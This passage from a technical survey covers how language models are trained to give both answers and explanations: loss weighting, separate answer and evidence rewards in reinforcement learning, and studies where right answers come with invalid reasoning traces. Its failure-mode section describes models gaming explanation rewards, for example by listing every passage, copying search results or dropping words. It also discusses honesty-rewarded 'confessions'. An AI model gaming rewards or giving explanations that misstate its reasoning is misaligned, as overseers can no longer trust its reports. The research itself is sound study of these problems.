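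Camburu and colleagues dealt with it by giving each loss a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6 because it gave the most accurate labels. They didn't consider the quality of the explanations in this choice, which may be one reason so few were correct. A designer who wants both could choose the $\alpha$ that gives the largest share of cases where the label and the explanation are both right.

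Shi and colleagues trained the model to produce the answer and the explanation each on its own, instead of one after the other. They averaged the loss over the answer's words and over the explanation's words separately, then added the two averages. This was the only one of their methods that consistently did better than training on answers alone, although the gain shrank from 3.6 points for the smallest model to 0.4 for the largest. Of the weights they tested for the two averages, equal weights worked best. When they mixed the same two kinds of training example but averaged the loss over all the words together, the 7B model scored 87.0%, below the 88.5% from answers alone. Both versions used the same explanations, so the explanations seem to have been helpful but to have outweighed the answers in the loss when all the words were averaged together.

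The weights can also change during training. *Balanced Thinking* gives the reasoning more weight at the start, then adjusts the balance smoothly. *Reason2Decide* (2025) trains the model first on explanations, then on both explanations and predictions. The second stage uses a weight of 0.7, which slightly favours the predictions because the model has already learned to explain.

Rosenbaum and colleagues used no weights. Their squared error on the explanation grows with the number of possible answers. An output of all zeros, for example, has an error of 1 if there is one possible answer and 3 if there are three. The explanation therefore counts for more on turns where more answers are possible. A weight on the second term might have reduced how much relevant-variable explanations harmed the agent's actions, but they don't report testing this.

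### One model or two

Separate models can't interfere with each other's learning, but nothing makes their outputs agree. One solution is to let the second model see only what the first one selected. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) did this on HotpotQA with three models. One picks the relevant paragraphs, another picks the supporting sentences, and a third answers the question from those sentences. The best system had an answer $F_1$ of 89.0% and a joint $F_1$ of 79.7%, compared with a joint $F_1$ of 40.9% for Yang and colleagues' original model. Much of the improvement must come from newer and larger language models. But removing irrelevant text matters too, since giving the models every paragraph instead of just the correct supporting facts lowered the answer $F_1$ by 17 to 21 points.

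This design suits story tasks whose explanations are sets of sentences. If the selector misses the sentence in which Mary moves to the office, the answering model can't use it. Barati and colleagues also trained some answering models to write a free-text explanation after the answer, but this didn't consistently improve the answers.

Training a model on answers alone and asking it for explanations later works badly. In *TLRD* (2026), language models trained only to predict labels from tabular data almost completely lost the ability to explain their predictions. When asked to, they often gave no explanation or produced malformed text. When one model, Gemma 3-12B, did explain its decisions, its predictions were worse than before training.

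A model that answers first usually learns during training to explain the correct answer, but during testing it has to explain its own answer, which may be wrong. *Reason2Decide* reduces this mismatch by gradually replacing the correct labels with the model's own predictions while it learns to explain. The possible-answer sets in e-QRAQ avoid the mismatch because they depend only on what the agent has been told. The correct explanation is therefore the same whichever answer the agent gives.

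### Human-written and generated targets

Camburu and colleagues checked 1,000 of their human-written explanations and found an error rate of 9.6%, even after automatic checks and a second round of annotation for explanations that only filled in a template. The rate was 19.6% for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, often because workers gave only part of the reason.

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) found that explanations written by language models were competitive with human ones and could significantly improve classifiers trained on them. Shi and colleagues found that explanations were much better when the generator saw the correct label, and that wrong labels led to incoherent ones. Zhu and colleagues instead kept only explanations that had led the generator to the right answer. Neither method guarantees a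 correct explanation, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) gives less weight to training examples whose explanation and answer are inconsistent.

Better answers don't show that the model has learned from the content of the explanations. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), Shah, Cogill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness. Adding explanations lowered the rating error in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. Random words taken from the explanations also helped, but less than the full explanations. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words keep the model from fitting the training ratings too closely. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) found that explanations with their words shuffled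 helped as much as the originals.

A close match to human explanations is also weak evidence of correctness. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), training raised the similarity between the average model explanation and the average human explanation to at least 0.99 out of 1 in every scenario. This measure compares overall content across many explanations, so it could miss a wrong name or a missing "not".

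A story simulator can check for such mistakes, but its targets must also leave out names still hidden from the agent. In the story about Charles and Paul, training on the target "$V_4$ is Charles, so Charles is on the porch" would teach the agent to make up the value of a hidden name and then base its answer on it.

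## Reinforcement learning with separate rewards for answer and explanation

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no target explanation from which it could copy a hidden name, so what it learns depends on what its rewards measure. *Learning to Query, Reason, and Answer Questions on Ambiguous Texts* (Guo et al., 2017) used a reward on the original QRAQ stories that depended on whether the final answer was correct, with a penalty for each step. The agents received no information about which variables were relevant.

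Such a reward can still teach an agent to ask questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and each query reduces the reward by $c$. In Joe's story, an agent that immediately answers "garage" earns 0.5 on average. An agent that asks until only one answer is possible needs 1.5 queries on average and earns $1 - 1.5c$. Asking gives a higher average reward if $c$ is below a third, but above that the best policy is to guess.

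The weakness of this reward is that it scores the whole episode with one number. If an agent asks a good question but misreads the reply, it answers wrongly, and training makes the good question less likely. In the story about Charles, the agent asked about a variable that didn't exist and then guessed correctly, so this reward would make the meaningless question more likely. Such errors average out over many episodes, but slowly. Working out which of several steps deserves the reward is known as the credit assignment problem.

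To get an upper bound for these agents, Guo et al. trained the same architectures with supervision on both which variables to ask about and what to answer. Adding a second reward for the explanation, which Rosenbaum and colleagues' loop allows for at every turn, falls between this supervision and the original agents' training. The reward uses the correct explanation from the simulator, but the agent still has to find that explanation itself.

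### Why the answer reward says little about evidence

In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) worked out mathematically what a second reward adds. Their model answers questions about documents of up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), divided into numbered passages. It first lists the passages it relies on and then answers. One training question asks why the Mehrikans, a people in a novel, disappeared despite winning a naval war. The correct list has four passages, covering the changing climate, disease and the falling population, the greed that led to the war, and the battle.

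Let $z_j$ be 1 if the model lists passage $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_j$ be the probability that it does. Training changes this probability through a number $s_j$, called a logit. The higher $s_j$ is, the more likely the model is to list the passage. The effect of $s_j$ on the expected reward $R$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial s_j} = \mathbb{E}[R\,(z_j - p_j)] = p_j(1-p_j)\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid z_j = 0]\big)$$

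The first step holds because the derivative of a list's log-probability with respect to $s_j$ is $z_j - p_j$. The second splits the average into lists that include passage $j$ and lists that don't. The final bracket is therefore the average reward with passage $j$ minus the average reward without it. If this difference is close to zero, training barely changes $p_j$.

Suppose the model lists each of the four needed passages independently with probability 0.1, and that it answers correctly, for a reward of 1, only if it lists all four. Without passage $j$ it earns nothing. With it, it still needs the other three, which it lists together with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The gradient is

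$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.00009$$

Now add an explanation reward of 0.25 for each needed passage on the list. Passage $j$ earns its 0.25 whether or not the others are there, which adds

$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.0225$$

This is 250 times as large. The comparison changes as the model improves:

| Probability of listing each needed passage | Gradient from the answer reward | Gradient from the explanation reward |
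|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00009 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.0225 |

The two rewards push equally hard towards complete lists at a probability of about 0.63. Above that, the answer reward pushes harder, so the explanation reward is most useful early in training.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound without the all-or-nothing assumption, so partial evidence can earn some reward. They show that the answer gradient for a passage is at most $p_j(1-p_j)$ times the most the passage could add to the reward, times the probability that the list already contains the passages that make it useful. In the Mehrikans example, the passage about the battle adds little to an answer that lacks the climate and the disease.

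The proof assumes that the expected answer reward depends only on which needed passages are on the list. In practice, the model still sees the whole document when it answers, so it can use passages it didn't list. The list then has less influence on the answer, and the answer reward provides even less information about what to list. The conclusion still holds, but a correct list may not show which passages the model used.

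### A reward that depends partly on the answer

Chen and colleagues score the list with the $F_\beta$ measure, here written $F$, and set $\beta = 2$ so that a missing passage costs more than an unnecessary one. If $r_{\text{ans}}$ is the answer reward, the total is

$$r = r_{\text{ans}} + \eta F + (1-\eta)\, r_{\text{ans}} F$$

The model always receives the second term, but it receives the third only if its answer is right. The parameter $\eta$ divides the explanation reward between these two terms, and Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1.

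Suppose the model lists five passages for the question about the Mehrikans, including three of the four it needs. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and $F$ is about 0.71. The model earns $1 + 0.071 + 0.643 \approx 1.71$ if its answer is right, but only 0.07 if it is wrong. Even a perfect list earns only 0.1 with a wrong answer, so the model gains little from better lists unless it also answers correctly.

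The proof covers a simpler reward that gives a fixed amount for each needed passage, regardless of the answer. Most answers are wrong at the start of training, so usually only the second term contributes. If $F$ were replaced by recall, that term would give a gradient of 0.00225 per passage in the example above, a tenth of the earlier figure but still 25 times the answer gradient.

Chen and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models. It samples several responses to the same question, here eight, and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_8$. In its usual form, each response gets an advantage

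$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, the group teaches the model nothing. In the four-passage example, only about one group in 1,250 would contain even one complete list, so with the answer reward alone nearly every group would be wasted.

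They trained three models on 46,000 questions and compared the results with supervised training and with answer-only rewards on the same data. The scores are answer accuracies in %:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Supervised | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RULER-QA | 62.8 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongBench v2 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
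| Llama 3.1 8B, LongReason | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RULER-QA | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LongBench v2 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LongReason | 66.5 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, RULER-QA | 75.2 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LongReason | 73.6 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 78.4 |

For the 14B model, adding the explanation reward raised accuracy from 73.2% to 88.9% on RULER-QA, a synthetic test with multi-step questions, and from 39.8% to 46.5% on LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about real documents. Training with the answer reward alone had made this model slightly worse on all three benchmarks.

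The benchmarks score only answers, so these results don't show how accurate the lists were on new documents. The labels are also less reliable than a simulator's, because a large language model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the questions, the answers and the lists of needed passages, then rated them itself. Chen and colleagues kept the items with the highest ratings.

Trained on the best-rated item for each document, the 7B model scored 38.6% on LongBench v2, compared with 36.6% for median items and 34.8% for the worst. Even training on the worst items with both rewards gave a higher score than training on the best items with the answer reward alone (32.4%). The rating covers the clarity of the question and the correctness of the answer as well as the evidence, so the drop isn't due to wrong evidence labels alone.

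Chen and colleagues also trained the 7B model on each reward separately, but only the model trained on both rewards kept improving. With the answer reward alone, the recall of the model's lists soon stopped rising, and its answers stopped improving too. With the explanation reward alone, recall rose and the LongBench v2 score improved quickly at first, but the score later fell because nothing rewarded the model for using the evidence well.

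A blend of 0.1 worked best for both models tested. At 0, a list earned no reward unless the answer was right, so rewards were again too rare at the start. At 1, a good list earned the same reward whether or not the answer was right, and the final scores were lower. Of the $\beta$ values tested, 2 worked best. Lower values made the model leave out needed passages, and higher values made it list too many irrelevant ones.

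### Sums, fallbacks and products

Other systems from 2026 combine the two rewards differently. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sums weighted scores for the evidence and the answer. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards evidence only when the answer receives no reward. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies the answer score by a measure of how much the answer depends on the evidence. *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assigns the explanation reward to the action that selected the evidence.

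The table shows what each reward would pay for the four combinations of right and wrong outputs.

| | Both right | Only the answer right | Only the explanation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | $1.5 + w_e + w_a$ | $1.5 + w_a$ | $1.5 + w_e$ | 1.5 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| *Evidence-RL* | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
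| Liu and colleagues | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | −0.35 |

Here $w_e$ and $w_a$ are the weights on evidence and answer. In the *Evidence-RL* row, an explanation counts as right if the answer depends strongly on the evidence, and as wrong if the answer depends on the evidence no more than on anything else. For the last row, we assume that the agent needs two documents and opens either both of them or a single irrelevant one.

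The gaps between the numbers matter more than their absolute values. A designer who wants fewer right answers with wrong explanations needs a large gap between the first two columns, but Zhong and colleagues' reward has no gap there. An agent that rarely answers correctly learns mostly from the gap between the last two columns.

Zhao and colleagues' task resembles the choice in a QRAQ story between answering and asking. The model receives a question with some retrieved documents, and it must either quote its evidence and answer or declare that the evidence is insufficient. It earns 0.5 for a valid format and another 1 for making the right choice. It also earns the weighted scores, but only if it correctly chooses to quote evidence. These scores measure how many words its evidence and answer share, in order, with the references. If the model correctly declares the evidence insufficient, it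 earns a total of 1.5, whatever answer it then gives from memory.

Another experiment rewarded only exact matches. On HotpotQA, answer accuracy barely changed, at 66.6% compared with 65.2% before, but the evidence score fell from 70.4 to 21.8. Monitoring only the answers would not have revealed this drop. A short answer matches its reference exactly fairly often, but a quoted passage rarely does, so the evidence rewards within most groups of responses would have been identical. Exact match may therefore be a poor reward for learning to explain answers, even if it is the best measure for testing explanations.

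With equal weights on the two rewards, the exact-match score for answers fell to 59.8% and the evidence score to 60.8. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

Zhong and colleagues train an agent that searches Wikipedia over several turns and writes a summary of the useful evidence after each search. If its final answer shares any words with the correct one, the agent earns the answer's $F_1$ score plus 0.1 for having searched. Otherwise, it earns 0.2 if the correct answer appears in its evidence. This gives partial credit to an agent that found the right information but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

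The evidence reward raised average accuracy over seven question sets only slightly, from 36.5% to 37.3%. Removing the summaries gave 36.9%, so asking for evidence without rewarding it was slightly worse than not asking. Oddly, the reward gives 0.15 to an answer with an $F_1$ of 0.05, less than it gives to an entirely wrong answer with the right evidence.

***Evidence-RL*.** This work concerns questions about images, and the reward doesn't involve a stated explanation at all. During training, a program blanks out the part of the image that probably contains the evidence and measures how much the model's probability for its own answer falls. It does the same with other parts of similar size. If the first drop is larger than the others, the evidence margin $m$ is positive, up to a maximum of 1. The reward is

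$$r = r_{\text{ans}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

In one example, two responses correctly state that a car has four wheels. The first assumes two at the front and two at the back, as on most cars. The second identifies one at the front, two at the rear and a spare. An answer-only reward would be the same for both, but this reward is 0.11 for the first and 0.78 for the second.

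With the same model, data and amount of training, the average over nine benchmarks was 73.8% with this reward and 61.2% with a reward for correctness alone. But multiplication also penalises correct answers that come from general knowledge. When asked for the mass of a cement truck and shown a blank image, the untrained model correctly picked 20 tons, while the trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image. This may be what the designer wants for a story task, since an agent should say where Mary is only if the story gives her location. A simulator could apply the same test by deleting the supporting fact.

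### Sending each reward to the right output

The simplest approach is to add the two rewards and apply the total to everything the agent did. In GRPO, every word of a response then gets the same advantage. Suppose an agent opens the two documents it needs, which earns 0.30, but then misreads them and answers wrongly. If the other responses in the group earned less, training will make both the good document selection and the misreading more likely.

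Liu and colleagues avoid this by placing the rewards at different points. Their agent sees short previews of five search results and chooses which to open. It earns 0.15 for each needed document it opens for the first time and loses 0.05 for each irrelevant one. If its final answer is wrong, it also loses 0.15 for every needed document it saw in a preview but never opened. The total selection reward is limited to between −0.6 and 0.6. The researchers attach the selection reward to the last token of the action that opened the documents, and the answer reward to the last token of the response.

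The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), credits each token with the rewards that come at or after it, minus an estimate of the rewards the agent could expect at that point. The 0.30 reward therefore counts towards the selection and the search query that led to it, but not towards the later misreading.

The agent first learned to open more documents and then to choose them better. Early in training, it opened 32% of the visible documents it needed on one set of questions and 42% on another. After about 100 updates, these figures were 74% and 81%, and the agent was opening 2.34 documents per question instead of 1.30. By the end, they were 74% and 88%, and it was opening slightly fewer documents, with a larger share of them relevant. Average answer accuracy rose from 37.1% to 39.3%, but Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the selection reward, so the gain may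 have other causes.

An agent with two separate outputs, like the network of Rosenbaum and colleagues, allows an even cleaner division. If $A_a$ and $A_e$ are the advantages for the action $a$ and the explanation $e$, the update in state $s$ can be

$$A_a \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) + A_e \nabla \log \pi(e \mid s)$$

Each reward then changes only the probability of its own output, although both rewards still affect the layers that the two outputs share. Applying the sum $A_a + A_e$ to both outputs would give the same update on average if the agent chooses them independently and neither reward depends on the other output. But the updates would be noisier, because a good explanation would sometimes raise the probability of a bad action.

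Which outputs each reward should apply to depends on the order in which the model writes them. When a model writes its evidence first and bases its answer on it, the answer reward should also apply to the evidence, because better evidence leads to better answers. When the explanation comes after the answer, this reasoning doesn't justify applying the explanation reward to the answer.

OpenAI's work on "confessions", published in December 2025, depends on rewarding a model's answer separately from its report on that answer. After GPT-5 Thinking had answered, the researchers asked it to report whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and this reward did not affect the answer's reward. If admitting a fault reduced the answer's reward, the model would learn to hide its faults, and if an honest report raised it, the model might learn to make mistakes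 that are easy to admit. The model often admitted to faults in its answers, and training made its reports modestly more honest.

Chen and colleagues deliberately do the opposite, making most of the reward for a list depend on the answer. This makes sense because their lists are a means of reaching the right answer. A report meant to reveal faults in the answer, however, must be able to receive full reward when the answer is bad. The possible-answer sets in e-QRAQ are closer to such a report, since a set that correctly shows the answer is a guess should receive full credit even when the answer is wrong.

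### How training goes wrong, and the signs

**Selecting everything.** If the explanation reward were recall alone, an agent could get the maximum by listing every passage. The $F_\beta$ score reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. With 64 passages, four of them needed, listing all 64 gives an $F_2$ of 0.25. Listing four passages with one correct also gives 0.25, so an agent that can't yet find the evidence has little reason to be selective. Under Liu and colleagues' reward, opening a document raises the expected reward once the chance that it is needed is above a quarter, even without the penalty for missed documents. An agent that is failing in this way gives longer explanations, and its recall rises while its precision falls. In Liu and colleagues' experiment precision rose as well, which suggests that their agent was choosing documents selectively.

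Zhong and colleagues' reward checks only that the correct answer appears in the agent's evidence. An agent could earn it by copying all the search results or by listing several candidate answers as "evidence". On a yes-or-no question, the correct word alone would be enough. Signs of this would include longer evidence and evidence that contains the answer but gives no reason for it. Comparing the evidence with labelled sentences, as Zhao and colleagues do, prevents most of this. Liu and colleagues also count only text that the search system inserted, so their agent can't earn the reward by writing its own "documents".

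Giving the explanation reward a small weight doesn't always keep its effect small. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the explanation reward whenever the answers don't differ. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and four of the explanations score 0.6 and four score 0.2. With an explanation weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.06 and 0.02. Their mean is 0.04 and their standard deviation is 0.02, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with four right answers earning 1 and four wrong ones earning 0 has the same advantages.

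This helps at the start, when the agent has nothing else to learn from. But on questions that stay too hard, it keeps training the agent to explain well without training it to answer. The last term in the *Evidence-RL* reward, meant as a tie-breaker, has the same problem, because when every answer in a group is wrong, that term alone determines which wrong answers become more likely. A designer can watch for this by recording how many groups have identical answer rewards and plotting the two rewards separately. If the explanation score keeps rising while answer accuracy is flat or falling, the explanation reward is probably dominating training, as it did when Chen and colleagues used it alone. Zhao and colleagues saw the reverse with exact matching, where the answers held steady while the evidence collapsed.

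When a reward averages a score over the words of an explanation, an agent can raise it by removing low-scoring words. In a variant of *Evidence-RL*, the reward measured how much each token of the reasoning depended on the evidence and averaged the results. The model learned to drop connecting words, which depend little on the image, until its reasoning on counting questions averaged only 3.6 tokens. It earned a higher reward during training than the standard version, but its average gain on the benchmarks was lower. Rewarding only the answer can also fail to preserve the quality of the reasoning text, which on story tasks can get worse while the answers improve.

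## How often correct answers come with wrong explanations

A model can give wrong explanations if it is rewarded only for its answers, and training it only on correct explanations doesn't prevent this either. Measuring how often correct answers come with wrong explanations requires a task in which a program can check every step. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that, like QRAQ, records the full structure of each problem. They trained language models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, each followed by a valid trace with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on new problems with up to 23 operations.

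### A word problem and its checker

One of the problems reads, in slightly simpler words:

1. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
2. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
3. Each estuary has 2 walruses.
4. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 22, so 39 becomes 16. The correct trace has five steps:

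| Symbol | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| $A$ | Manatees per salt marsh | $3 + w = 21$ |
| $Q$ | Salivary glands per manatee | $A = 21$ |
| $m$ | Organs per manatee | $Q + w = 39$, which becomes 16 |
| $z$ | Organs per salt marsh | $A \times m = 336$, which becomes 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem never defines the last two quantities, so the model has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands.

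The checker applies four tests. A trace must define every symbol before using it, use exactly the quantities that the problem's structure requires at each step, contain no arithmetic errors, and end with the quantity in the question. A trace with $21 \times 16 = 15$ fails on arithmetic, and one that stops at $m$ fails because it never calculates the quantity for the salt marsh. A trace that calculates $m$ as $A + w$ also fails, because the structure requires $Q$ instead of $A$. Its final answer would still be 14, since $A$ and $Q$ are both 21.

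### Right answers, invalid traces

These are the results for 4,096 problems at each length:

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid trace | 4,027 | 3,154 | 1,626 |
| Right answer, invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Wrong answer, valid trace | 20 | 132 | 109 |
| Wrong answer, invalid trace | 29 | 554 | 1,611 |
| Share of right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

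At the longest length in the training data, almost every right answer comes with a valid trace. At 23 operations, nearly a third of right answers come with an invalid one. Doubling the amount of training lowered this share only to about 29%.

A valid trace predicts a correct answer much more reliably than the reverse. When the trace is valid, the answer is correct 99.5% of the time at 15 operations and 93.7% of the time at 23. Most exceptions arise because the checker ignores how a step combines its quantities.

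A reader can spot some errors, such as an undefined symbol, from the trace alone, but must compare the trace with the problem to find others. Among correct answers with invalid traces, errors that required this comparison accounted for 19 of 20 cases at 15 operations, 200 of 256 at 20, and 384 of 750 at 23. None of these traces had arithmetic errors, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

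At 23 operations, 377 of the 750 traces used a wrong quantity as an input at least once. In 234 of them, the wrong step still gave the right value. In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the wrong value affected later steps but the answer was still right, and in four the model never used the wrong value again. Correct answers by luck are more common here than in ordinary arithmetic because there are only 23 possible values and many quantities are zero. They can also occur in stories, where an agent that follows John instead of Mary will answer correctly whenever the two end up in the same place.

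The checker is also strict. Using $A$ instead of $Q$ in the manatee problem is sound, because the problem states that they are equal. In another trace, the model added 7 to an owl's number of cells instead of its number of organs, and the answer was still correct only because both numbers were zero. Puduppully and colleagues count both kinds of substitution together. If every step with the right value counted as sound, the share of right answers with invalid traces at 23 operations would fall from 31.6% to about 22%. Accepting every trace that the checker couldn't parse would lower it to about 7%. The share depends heavily on how strict the checker is, but it rises with length under all three standards.

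A neat trace can also be misleading, because its neatness may come from the training traces rather than from the model planning which quantities it needs. At 15 operations, 99.9% of the model's traces contained no unnecessary quantities, but this fell to 40.2% when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything in the problem.

They also changed the question but not the rest of the problem. In the training problems, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain. When they asked about a different quantity, the share of right answers with padded traces rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations. Most of the padding came from the calculation for the original question. For example, when asked only about the manatee's salivary glands, the model tended to calculate the organs as well.

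### Training on broken traces

Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces. In one version they swapped traces between problems, so that each problem had the right answer but somebody else's working. In another they took the first sentences of each trace and put the tokens in random order. The table shows answer accuracy in %:

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
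|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on swapped or scrambled traces produced no valid traces. For example, when asked about a shark's bones, the model trained on swapped traces wrote three lines about canned peas, chicken wings and broth, all equal to zero, and then correctly answered 11.

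The model with swapped traces was 82% accurate overall, but the model that wrote no trace did better, so the swapped traces did not help. Both models could solve short problems without written working. On problems with 20 operations, both did little better than the roughly 15% accuracy they would have got by always answering zero.

When 10% of the sentences in the traces were scrambled, the model was as accurate as with valid traces, apart from differences small enough to be chance. With 30% scrambled, it solved 74.9% of the problems with exactly 15 operations, three times as many as the model without traces. One of its traces began with an unreadable jumble, and two of the readable steps that followed used the values 13 and 22 without defining them. Both were correct values for quantities it should have calculated earlier. An invalid trace can therefore contain useful computation, and failing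 the checker doesn't show that a model guessed.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) also found correct answers with wrong explanations, in models trained to solve mazes. The models wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by a path to the goal, and a program replayed the steps to check them. Among correct paths, the share with valid steps fell from 93% on mazes easier than those in training to 52% on the hardest.

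Swapped traces helped a lot with mazes, unlike with the word problems. On the same type of maze as in training, one model found 83.3% of paths after training on swapped traces, 79.9% after training on valid ones and 10.0% after training on paths alone. On an unfamiliar, cave-like type of maze, another model reached 95.4% with swapped traces and 62.1% with valid ones. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes differ in structure but not in size, while longer word problems require more consecutive calculations, which the model can't do without writing them down.

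Reinforcement learning sometimes made correct answers less likely to come with valid traces. On one type of maze, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On another type, accuracy rose and validity stayed at about 97% to 98%.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to leading models, which are much larger and have learned from ordinary text. But the setting they studied is unusually favourable, with perfect training data and a fixed notation, so their figures don't obviously overstate the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the mazes.

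### Questions about texts, including the bAbI stories

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, also started from existing language models and tested them on questions about texts. They used rules to split each question into two steps that a program could check: classifying the question and finding the relevant facts. For example, one text lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan, and the question is who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace classifies the relation as "during" and cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

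For comparison, they built traces with the wrong category and wrong facts but correct answers. After training on these, Llama 3.2 1B classified the relation in this example as "overlap" and cited a job at an air force college in 1959, but still correctly answered with the museum.

One of their three datasets consists of 11 of the bAbI tasks, with 3,773 training questions and 376 test questions. These are the results in %:

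| Model and training | Answers right | Category right | Facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, answers only | 97.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B, correct traces | 94.4 | 60.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, incorrect traces | 95.2 | 17.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, answers only | 96.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, correct traces | 94.4 | 61.7 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, incorrect traces | 86.2 | 3.5 | 0 |

After training on correct traces alone, both models answered 94% of the questions correctly but cited the right facts for only a quarter of them. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since a bAbI story can have a second valid explanation that the label omits. Oddly, the two models also got exactly the same score for facts, which may mean that the format of certain tasks determined much of the result.

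On the other datasets, too, training on correct traces didn't consistently lead to higher accuracy than training on incorrect ones. On questions about overlapping dates, like the one about Hasratyan, Qwen3 1.7B scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. The larger Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher with correct traces (82.0% versus 79.3%). Both small models also scored higher with correct traces on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

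The best-known figure from this work is that only 28% of all test problems had both a correct trace and a correct answer. Bhambri and colleagues' project page says that correct traces led to correct answers "only 28% of the time", which sounds as if 72% of correct traces led to wrong answers.

On bAbI, the trace and the answer were both right for 22.6% of the questions, and the answer was right but the trace was wrong for 71.5%. Since the facts were right for only 24.7%, at least 91% of the correct traces must have come with a right answer. As with the word problems, a correct trace was good evidence of a right answer, but most right answers came with a wrong trace.

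Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces preceded wrong answers more often on the other two datasets, in up to 51.8% of cases on the date questions and 94.8% on the search questions. The model answered about a third of the search questions correctly, so the 94.8% can't be a share of all questions and is probably a share of the correct traces.

They conclude from a statistical test that whether a trace is correct is independent of whether the answer is correct. But they ran this test only on models trained on incorrect traces, and failing to find a relationship doesn't prove there is none. The bAbI figures for models trained on correct traces don't establish whether the two are related either, because nearly all the answers were right regardless of whether the trace was.

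### The traces that people find clear

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate explanations of answers to the date questions from 1 to 5. Each person saw five examples of one kind of trace.

| Trace | Helped the reader understand the conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the R1 trace | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written after the R1 trace | 4.29 | 2.92 |
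| Correct trace built by rules | 4.86 | 2.31 |

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model whose long traces often reconsider earlier steps. Training on them gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the models tested, while training on the short, rule-built traces, which people found clearest, gave the lowest. Length could explain much of this, because a two-sentence trace is easy to follow, but a long one gives the model more space to work out the answer.

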